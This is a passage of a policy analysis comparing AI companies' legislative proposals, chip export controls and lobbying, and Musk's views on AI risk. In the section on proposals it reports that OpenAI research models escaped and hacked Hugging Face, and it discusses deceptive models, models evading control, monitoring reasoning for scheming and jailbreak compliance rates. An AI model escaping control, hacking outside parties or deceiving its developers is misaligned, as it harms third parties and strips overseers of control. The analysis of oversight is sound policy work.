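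On 7 December, after Bullock wrote that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions, Amodei gave his own explanation in a long post. He said some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language and that his team had gone beyond that task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a fuller account in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). It reports that he took responsibility for two mistakes, packaging the text to look like a complete bill and writing the clause on state laws too broadly. He wrote that he had not read the document himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, just as he had worked closely on SB 1047.

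The blanks in the document support Amodei's claim that it was unfinished. But in October the spokesperson had called it "this bill" and described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", which suggests it was more than a drafting exercise. Congressional staff who ask a company for legal text may also copy it, whatever the company intended. So the draft is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic's Washington office would have accepted, and weaker evidence of what Amodei wanted. He also wrote that Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A company with a settled plan to freeze state law probably would not have done that unless its state and federal teams did not coordinate. By the time of the post, he had set out his own legislative principles in a November essay.

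### Which of the companies' fears the texts would catch

All four texts cover the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are not among the four risks Anthropic names. None of the four texts names harmful manipulation, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all list it in their safety documents.

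Misalignment is harder for these proposals to address. Under the OpenAI blueprint, CAISI would test models before public release, so its tests would do nothing about a misaligned model that the company used only for its own research. The periodic assessments would cover such models but could not stop their use. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to report on an internal model if it was substantially riskier than the ones they sell. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use most clearly. Evaluators would have to examine internal use, developers would normally send Commerce a summary of its risks every three months, and the Secretary could suspend a model while it was still in development.

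In July 2026, OpenAI's research models escaped and hacked the company Hugging Face. Whether a developer would have to report such an incident depends on how each proposal defines one. In its blueprint, published a month earlier, OpenAI asked for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which might not have covered this one. Anthropic's framework counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause would apply if the models had deceived their developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model and would give the developer 72 hours to report it. It also restores the duty to report deceptive models, which had been dropped from the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

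Reporting an escape is easier than acting on it. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs a few million dollars falls far below the harm threshold in Anthropic's October draft. Commerce could argue that a model that has escaped once may do something worse next time, but would have to persuade a judge that the worse event was imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could act without persuading a judge first.

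OpenAI's blueprint gives the most attention to recursive self-improvement, which it describes as potentially the most important frontier safety issue of the coming decade. It would have CAISI develop ways to measure self-improvement and make developers share their figures. Khan objects that the companies would help design the measure and also supply its data. Even a perfect measure wouldn't give anyone the power to act on the result. Anthropic included automated research among its four risks in June, but it isn't among the grounds for blocking a model that Politico found in the October draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to connect automated research to a weapon, an autonomous attack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

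None of the four texts would require evaluators to look for the use of AI to seize power, a danger Amodei ranked above attacks by small groups. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. An evaluator with full access to a company's internal models might notice executives using them suspiciously, but would have no clear duty to report it. The texts also don't cover slow structural harms such as job losses. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, whereas the June draft combined deaths from many incidents.

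An order blocking a model would have to come before its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. After that, the order would do little good. The FRONTIER Act treats publication of the weights as a possible reason for a new risk report. OpenAI's blueprint ties government testing most clearly to release, but includes no power to act on the result. The FRONTIER Act includes that power, but lets evaluators set their own timetable as long as they report every six months. A law that combined the testing in OpenAI's blueprint with the FRONTIER Act's emergency order would address the danger of misuse better than either company's proposal does.

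## Chip export controls and competition with China

If the US government gained the power to block dangerous models, that power would not extend to developers in China. Its main way to slow those developers is to restrict the chips they train on, and Anthropic has urged both the Biden and Trump administrations to do so. Other companies have cited competition with China when asking for lighter rules at home or more freedom to sell abroad.

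### How the controls work

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the number keeps growing. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US Commerce Department, cites an estimate that the computing power behind notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. US export law also covers many chips made abroad, because they depend on American technology.

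A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to sell advanced chips to China. The bureau introduced its main controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. If the limit stays fixed while American chips improve, Chinese developers have to train on ever older hardware. Anthropic cited an estimate that this could make training ten times as expensive for them by 2027.

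In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing for chips to most of the world. Amodei described the rule's three groups of countries in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The first included most developed countries, and the third included China and Russia. Countries in the second group could host large numbers of chips if the operators guaranteed they were not a front for China. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule, but in May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce it.

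### Anthropic's argument

Across its submissions and Amodei's essays, Anthropic makes roughly this argument:

1. AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies may arrive within a few years.
2. An authoritarian state that led in it could entrench its rule and dominate other countries.
3. A clear lead would give democracies room to develop AI carefully.
4. Computing power largely decides who leads, and democracies control the supply of the best chips.
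5. Democracies should therefore deny those chips to China.

Anthropic has pushed back the date in the first premise. In April 2025 it expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Thirteen months later, in *2028* (2026), it expected transformative systems by 2028. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, mocked powerful AI as always two years away in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. A delay of about a year doesn't refute the forecast, especially as models have continued to improve quickly, but the case for controls depends heavily on timing. Amodei said in 2025 that China would probably close the gap in chips over ten or twenty years. Controls could decide who gets powerful AI first if it arrives before then, but if it arrives later, they may have achieved little except to push China to make its own chips sooner.

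The second premise rests on the claim that dictators have always needed people to carry out repression and that AI could replace them. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance. On military power, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

Ding thinks this greatly overestimates how fast armies and economies absorb new technology. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also doubts that repression would spread around the world just because China kept pace in AI. The history of electricity is a weaker guide to software, though. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they usually do. A country that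 got such a model first could use it for hacking long before its army learned to use AI in battle, so the premise holds better for cyberattacks than for general military dominance.

### One race, opposite requests

In 2025, OpenAI campaigned for preemption, arguing that state rules might let China overtake the United States because the American lead was small. Anthropic agreed that the lead was small but concluded that the United States should slow China down with chip controls. A government could do both, but chip controls burden Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them, while lighter rules at home leave Americans with less protection from the developer asking for those rules.

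| Company | What it said the race required | How its business would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and access to foreign data centres | Weaker Chinese competitors, and less competition for chips |
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, and chip exports to more countries that accept American terms | Fewer duties, and more places to build and sell |
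| Google | Fewer burdens on American cloud companies abroad | More foreign customers for its computing power |
| Microsoft | Freer exports to friendly countries | More foreign customers for its computing power |
| Nvidia | Sales to China, so that developers there keep using American chips | A very large market |

The companies' positions on chips closely match their businesses. Google, which makes its own chips and rents out computing power abroad, complained in its March 2025 submission to the White House that the Diffusion Rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that limits on countries such as Switzerland and India would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Oracle, another cloud company, called the rule unworkable in *America Last* (2025) and argued that American industry had never won by competing in "small yards".

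Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the stance of Microsoft and Nvidia, but those two companies have different interests. Microsoft opposed controls that would have limited its own data centres, but in November 2025 it publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft is one of the biggest of those buyers, so the bill would have improved its supply of chips.

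Nvidia's argument for selling to China has substance. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they have to write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei can then offer the rest of the world a complete alternative. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. That August, OpenAI's Altman told reporters his instinct was that such controls don't work, because people might build their own factories or find other ways round them. Yet OpenAI's March 2025 submission had proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries, with more countries in the first and China still in the last.

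Competition with China is a better argument for chip controls than for weaker state laws, because a chip shortage could set a developer back a year or more and safety paperwork could not. Effective controls would also weaken OpenAI's case against domestic rules, because a country with a secure lead can accept some delay.

### How far behind a shortage of chips puts China

Amodei has estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to about a quarter every year, as developers find more efficient methods. A developer with less computing power can therefore match today's best model later, once it has become cheap enough:

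years behind = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Anthropic cites a study estimating that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If Chinese developers' effective computing power grew fourfold each year without additional chips, China would be 1.7 years behind. But they also get more chips each year, and Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing power in their training runs was tripling annually. Including that growth raises the yearly gain to twelvefold and cuts the delay to about one year. Both figures roughly match the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure.

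The actual lead has been shorter. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download. At the faster rate of gain, a six-month lead implies an effective advantage of only about 3.5 to 1. The lead may be shorter partly because a country can concentrate its chips on a few important training runs, so national totals exaggerate the difference between the best models. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close because they have talented researchers, but also because they get around the controls.

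Anthropic treats strong Chinese models as a sign that the controls have loopholes and weak ones as a sign that the controls work, so almost no Chinese model could count as evidence against the policy. Its statistical evidence is also inconclusive. Epoch found that growth in Chinese training runs slowed sharply from late 2021, but the main controls came in October 2022, so something else must have started the slowdown. Testimony from Chinese developers is more convincing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said the embargo on advanced chips was his company's main constraint, though Chinese officials and state media present the controls as futile.

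China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Huawei's newest AI chip did about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's best system, and that only a fifth of the chips produced for an earlier Huawei model were free of defects. In 2026 it cited an analysis that put Huawei's total output at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. The share falls partly because Nvidia is growing fast, and 4% of Nvidia's output is still enough for some very large training runs. The shortage would limit China more in running thousands of experiments or serving hundreds of millions of users.

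### Smuggling, rented chips and copied models

In April 2025, Anthropic warned that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. That is around a million chips, on the rough assumption that each chip and its supporting equipment use about 1.5 kilowatts. Anthropic was right that smuggling was serious, but Amodei had also predicted that smugglers couldn't operate on the scale of the largest American data centres, which still seems true.

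Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips legally, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia, and asked the government to close the loophole. The Commerce Department did so on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model.

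The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption spares Google and Microsoft much of what cloud companies disliked about the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the effect on Chinese models isn't yet visible.

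Chip controls do less to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told senators that Chinese laboratories used distillation to make up for their lack of computing power. Anthropic argues that chip controls would still help somewhat, because distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power. It also wants Congress to clarify that using fraudulent accounts to collect answers for distillation is illegal. The request addresses the danger, but granting it would also protect Anthropic's product from cheaper imitations.

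Even successful controls would only delay some dangers. CAISI found that when testers used a common technique to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If controls delayed a Chinese developer's release of such a model by a year, defenders would have another year to prepare, but criminals could still download the model once it was released.

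### Washington's changes of direction

Anthropic's plan also depends on American governments keeping the controls in place. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department assessed applications to export certain chips. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

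Many of those chips may never have reached China. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, and then stopped shipping them. In less than a year, the same administration approved large sales to Chinese companies and restricted what they could rent abroad. Amodei has supported two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would tighten the controls.

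### Do controls cause the race?

Ding's most serious objection is that controls may worsen the rivalry they are supposed to manage. They give China a reason to build a chip industry that no future American government could restrict. They also make cooperation on safety harder, including any agreement that used chips to verify what each side was doing. Amodei's comparison with swordsmen strengthens this objection. If Chinese leaders believe that falling three years behind would leave them defenceless, they have strong reason to speed up and would find it hard to trust the country trying to hold them back.

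Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its major chip programmes years before the controls, and that the investment hasn't produced enough advanced chips. It also thinks China is more likely to negotiate about safety with a country that is well ahead. Amodei doubts that either side would slow down much, but in 2025 he supported talks and thought a narrow agreement on AI systems acting against human interests might be possible if the evidence became strong enough.

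The reply shows that controls didn't start the race, but they may still affect its speed. Amodei conceded that they would probably stimulate Chinese chipmaking. He is betting that a lead over the next decade is worth facing a stronger competitor afterwards, which again depends on powerful AI arriving soon. The claim about negotiations also leaves out that a large lead gives the stronger side less reason to accept limits on itself, even as it gives the weaker side a reason to bargain.

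The third premise, that a lead makes developers more careful, has mixed support. OpenAI's campaign against state rules in 2025 is good evidence that fear of China makes safety laws harder to pass. But a shortage of chips in China would not slow the race among American companies, so Anthropic's argument also depends on domestic safety rules. The company's warnings about China may make those rules harder to pass, because legislators can use them to argue against any delay.

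### What Anthropic gains and gives up

It is hard to infer Anthropic's motives from its support for controls, because it has both safety and commercial reasons to favour them. Some of its wording also goes further than the danger it describes would justify. In 2025 it wanted new AI infrastructure built "in America and by American firms", although data centres in Japan or the Netherlands would also keep the technology from dictators. Amodei's proposal in a later essay fits the danger better. He suggests sharing chips within a coalition of countries that reject AI-powered repression, which others could join if they met its standards.

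Anthropic kept asking for strict export controls after the government changed. Its 2025 submission flattered the new administration by praising the export controls of Trump's first term, but asked it to keep a rule that Biden had issued. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the plan the White House published that July, but still called for strict controls. Anthropic also risked offending Nvidia, which supplies some of its chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months after that agreement, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic could take this risk more easily than most developers because it also trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

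Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was lost sales. It already refused to serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by groups from unsupported countries such as China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later put it at several hundred million. Both figures come from the company. A loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been about 3 to 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue that October.

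The ban also had commercial advantages. It made it harder for Chinese companies to copy Claude through foreign subsidiaries, and it appealed to American officials a few weeks after Anthropic had won its Pentagon contract. But the contract was worth at most $200 million, no more than Anthropic was likely to lose in sales, and the company could have tried to block distillation without turning away every Chinese-owned customer. A ratio of about 2 in favour of sincere fear seems reasonable for the ban, compared with barely more than 1 for Anthropic's support of export controls.

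## Google's lobbying compared with Google DeepMind's account of risk

Google complained about chip controls in a few paragraphs of its twelve-page submission of 13 March 2025 on the White House's AI Action Plan. About three weeks later, Google DeepMind published its paper on the dangers of AGI. No election or new discovery about AI came between the two documents, so any difference between them must have another cause.

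### What Google asked for

Google's *Response* to the government's request for advice (2025) argued that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Most of its requests would have helped Google grow. The company wanted more electricity for data centres, the right to train models on publicly available copyrighted material, easier ways to challenge bad patents, and purchasing rules that encourage agencies to buy cloud services from several suppliers.

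Google wanted the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models and rely mainly on voluntary measures instead. The Commerce Department would create voluntary tests for major risks, write guidance on security, and help a private testing industry develop. Google thought the government's own testing was most useful where officials have special expertise, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

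It also proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer works with its own government on narrow national security tests and other countries accept the results. This would spare a company that sells worldwide a lot of duplicated work, and might lead governments to agree on how much risk is too much. But if the tests were voluntary at home, foreign governments would rely on whatever testing the developer had agreed to.

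Google also made two requests that would have limited what any law could demand. It opposed "overbroad disclosure requirements", which it said could expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get round safeguards. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers or users misuse a model.

Three months later, Google's lobbyists were urging senators to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. Three trade associations to which Google belongs, the CCIA, TechNet and INCOMPAS, also supported preemption. Google had requested the same thing under its own name, so it cannot easily attribute the associations' position to their other members. The CCIA and another association, Tech:NYC, also opposed New York's RAISE Act, but this is weaker evidence of Google's own view.

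In Europe, Google lobbied privately against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, then signed all three chapters of the Code of Practice in 2025. When it signed, it warned that the rules might slow AI in Europe and objected to parts that could delay approvals or expose trade secrets. Google has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs the code, so signing was a small concession, though Meta refused to make it.

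### What Google DeepMind's leaders have proposed

Hassabis has wanted more than this for years. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. He hoped the world would later add a counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, for research on AI safety, and perhaps one day an auditing body like the IAEA. In June 2026 he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), which hosted him.

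A month later, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body that he hoped would lead to international standards. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

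Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted most of the board's members to be independent and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

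The compulsory version of this plan is stronger than OpenAI's blueprint because a failed test would block a release. Its weak point is how it defines a frontier model. Hassabis would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks and raise them as AI improves. This avoids the problems of measuring computing power, but a model as dangerous as today's best would eventually fall below the threshold and need no test. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have today's cyber capabilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. Many of those models could be some way behind the frontier.

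When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Hassabis replied that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, called the proposal "worth considering" (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

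Neither man was running the laboratory by then. Hassabis had given up its daily management on 5 August to concentrate on "the big picture", and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Pichai telling staff that day that "we have to accelerate all this work". The accord Google signed at the White House in September contained no commitment to slow down, although Pichai could consistently want to go faster until an agreement to slow down binds everyone.

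### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

The table compares the remedies Google DeepMind's researchers favoured with what Google requested and what Hassabis proposed.

| Kind of risk | Researchers' remedy, April 2025 | Google's requests, March 2025 | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safeguards, monitoring, restricted access and security | Voluntary federal tests, and no liability for users' misuse | Cyber and biological tests, compulsory later |
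| Misalignment | Better training and oversight, with limits on what a model can do | Nothing specific | Tests for deception, and reasoning that people can read |
| Mistakes | Testing, staged release, and keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses | Rules for particular uses, and existing safeguards for national security | Nothing specific |
| Structural risk | New norms and institutions | Education and retraining | Common tests and a possible slowdown |

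On misuse, Google asked for useful government tests but resisted responsibility for the safeguards. It argued that a developer can often see little or nothing of how a business uses its model. Yet Shah and colleagues rely on the developer to monitor use and restrict access. The two positions can be compatible, because Google can monitor its own chatbot more easily than a model that a bank has built into its software. In the same passage, Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for it. By that principle, a developer should be liable for misuse that its own safeguards could have stopped.

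In its submission, Google mentioned progress towards AGI but treated it mainly as a matter of American leadership and national security. Google also wanted the US government to oppose foreign "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, although a misaligned model can be dangerous while its developer is still building it.

Hassabis's plan fits this danger better. He asks for readable reasoning, as do Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper. In an essay, they argue that reading a model's reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception, according to the DeepMind Institute, a publishing platform that Google researchers started. But the review he proposes, like the one in the June 2026 executive order, could come too late if the company is already using the model internally.

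Google's preference for regulating particular uses is well suited to addressing mistakes, because an error matters more in an emergency room than in autocorrect. Google also asked the government to keep its existing restrictions and minimum safeguards for AI in national security, which closely fits Shah and colleagues' warning about military mistakes.

Google's own conduct fits it less well. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and it had more control over that contract than over federal guidelines. Several employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alex Turner, a core contributor to the 2025 paper, also left. He says he tried and failed to stop Google from accepting terms that allowed almost any military use, including autonomous weapons.

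### Structural risk

Structural risks often require new norms and institutions. Google's lobbyists are better placed to ask for these than Google DeepMind's engineers, because they deal with governments every day.

Google asked for little on jobs. It told the White House that AI would probably contribute to "important shifts in the future of work", and requested AI education, retraining and easier recruitment of foreign experts. Retraining helps workers who lose their jobs while other jobs remain, but it would help much less if AGI could take over most non-physical work.

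The laboratory's own economists have considered stronger remedies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judged eleven policies by their effect on people's welfare and democratic power, by whether governments could carry them out, and by how well they would hold up in different futures. A Google DeepMind paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* compared 24 measures and recommended a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy. Under such a tax, people who earn less than some threshold receive money from the state:

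payment = rate × (threshold − earnings)

With a hypothetical threshold of $40,000 and rate of 50%, someone who earns $20,000 would receive $10,000, and someone whose job had disappeared would receive $20,000. The payment rises as wages fall, whether or not there is another job to train for. It would require a lot of tax revenue, and a company that profits from automation would be an obvious source. Google did not propose anything like this payment in its submission.

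The race between developers is another structural risk, and Google's requests in 2025 were in tension with its researchers' advice about it. Shah and colleagues wanted broad agreement on safety standards so that competition would not weaken them. Google told the White House that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition, and asked it to remove rules that slowed American companies. Google also supported international technical standards, but the ones it described would have left the main tests voluntary.

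Hassabis's standards body addresses the race much more directly, by holding every frontier developer to the same tests. Federal supervision might also make a joint slowdown legally safer, because American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output.

A body that tests models one at a time could still miss some structural harm. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economic effects of AI depend on how well many AI agents coordinate, as well as on what each can do. A model might pass every test alone and still help transform a labour market once millions of copies work together.

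Google wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster, and not to impose special requirements on a system just because it includes AI. It asked for nothing to prevent the gradual handover of political decisions to AI, or a dictatorship that AI surveillance makes permanent. Faster adoption with fewer special checks is reasonable for software that sorts email, but for software that drafts regulations or decides who gets benefits, it would speed up the handover that Google's researchers described.

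Hassabis wrote that questions about the economy, values and human purpose "should not be left to technologists alone". He is right, but someone still has to put proposals before a legislature, and Google was willing to lobby on copyright and government purchasing.

### Three explanations for the gap

Perhaps the paper expressed the views of researchers rather than the company. The DeepMind Institute warns that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view". Legg described a similar division in April 2025, when he told Axios that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere" but not among researchers (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). A lobbyist writing to the new administration a few weeks earlier had good reason to avoid the word "safety".

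But the separation is far from complete. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turns much of the researchers' account of misuse and misalignment into company policy. Google's March submission also included a request for research on "tamper-proofing" models, which suggests that people who understood safety work helped to write it. Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when he took his plan to the administration. The separation may also become a weaker excuse, since employees told Fortune (2026) that the August reorganisation brings the laboratory closer to the rest of Google.

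Google's wider business explains more. Only about one of the submission's twelve pages deals with the risks of frontier models, while energy, data, patents, cloud purchasing and foreign trade fill most of the rest. Google sells AI to employers and government agencies, so measures that slow its adoption would reduce Google's sales. This accounts well for Google's silence on the handover of decisions, but not for its request for preemption. OpenAI, which had no search engine or large cloud business, asked for preemption in the same month. Any frontier developer might want one set of rules, and that is enough to explain the request.

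Google might also have sincerely believed that voluntary measures were enough. Its researchers warned that premature regulation could backfire, and it had already adopted a safety framework. In the submission, it called model cards (public reports on a model's abilities and tests) "already an industry norm". Twelve days later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and published the card about three weeks after that. Google described the early version as experimental, but people were already using it, and the delay shows how easily a company can postpone a voluntary measure.

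Confidence in voluntary measures may explain Google's position in early 2025, but it is also hard to reconcile with what Google DeepMind has since written. In its framework, it concedes that some protections work only if every relevant developer adopts them. Demis Hassabis, its best-known leader, no longer has that confidence. He wrote in July 2026 that the field was not giving itself the time and space to get the next step right, and he wanted compulsory tests to follow the voluntary ones.

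Hassabis's plan needs the same scrutiny as his competitors' proposals. In the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing powerful new models. A company that has fallen behind can gain from tests or a slowdown that delay the leaders. But Hassabis had argued for international oversight since at least 2023, and his plan would eventually let an outside body keep Google's models off the American market. A ratio of about 1.5 in favour of sincere fear seems fair for Hassabis. We can infer much less from it about Google, which formally asked the White House for voluntary tests.

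## Elon Musk and xAI: fear of extinction and company conduct

Musk both gives the warnings and controls xAI, so the company can't attribute a gap between its warnings and its lobbying to different writers, as Google partly can. He has described the danger in starker terms than any of his competitors, which makes xAI a good case for studying what such a fear changes in practice.

### Musk's warnings

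*With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits a remark Musk made in October 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI and nearly nine years before he announced xAI. His estimates of the risk since then have been fairly steady. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% to 20%, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan it was 20%. When The Economist asked him in July 2026 whether the 10% to 20% range still held, he didn't dispute it, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026). In September 2026, Senator Cruz said Musk had given him the same range, though his account is second-hand (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026).

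Musk hasn't explained how he arrives at these numbers. He talks mostly about a superintelligence that no longer needs people, which is a form of misalignment, but he seldom describes how it would come about. His tone has also become more resigned. At a conference in Los Angeles in September 2026, he answered questions about AI by joking that we are all going to die anyway, as TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) reported. In December he listed AI, which he is helping to build, with natural disasters and world war as things that could always bring humanity close to extinction, according to Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026).

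In March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. Only OpenAI was known to have a model as good as GPT-4, so a pause would have given xAI time to hire people and buy chips before OpenAI trained a more powerful one. His signature is therefore little evidence of his motives. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Musk was not among its first signatories, but this is little evidence either, since he had already signed a stronger demand.

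### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

Musk's remedy is an AI that tries as hard as possible to find the truth. In an April 2023 television interview, he argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to how people could hunt down all the chimpanzees but choose not to.

The comparison with chimpanzees weakens Musk's argument, because people find chimpanzees fascinating and have still destroyed much of their habitat and experimented on them. A curious superintelligence might keep only a few thousand humans for study. Also, nobody has shown how to reliably train a model to have a particular lasting goal, so a developer that wanted a curious AI might get one that had only learned to sound curious.

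Musk also has a better argument, that training an AI to say false things is dangerous. He often cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills the crew after being ordered to hide the purpose of their mission. Concealment makes misalignment hard to detect, and a model that answered honestly about its plans would be much easier to supervise. But this kind of honesty is different from having accurate opinions about politics or physics, since a model could have those and still lie about whether it had finished a task.

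### The case for building it anyway

In July 2023, when he announced xAI, Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence might destroy humanity.
2. Other companies will build it whatever he does.
3. The world is safer if a careful developer is among the leaders.
4. xAI is a careful developer.

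Anthropic relies on much the same argument. Its weak point is that a new competitor also speeds up the race. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if some other company builds superintelligence first, *q* the chance if xAI does, *s* the chance that xAI gets there first, and *r* the risk added because everyone hurries to keep up with one more rival. Founding xAI made the world safer only if

*s* × (*p* − *q*) > *r*

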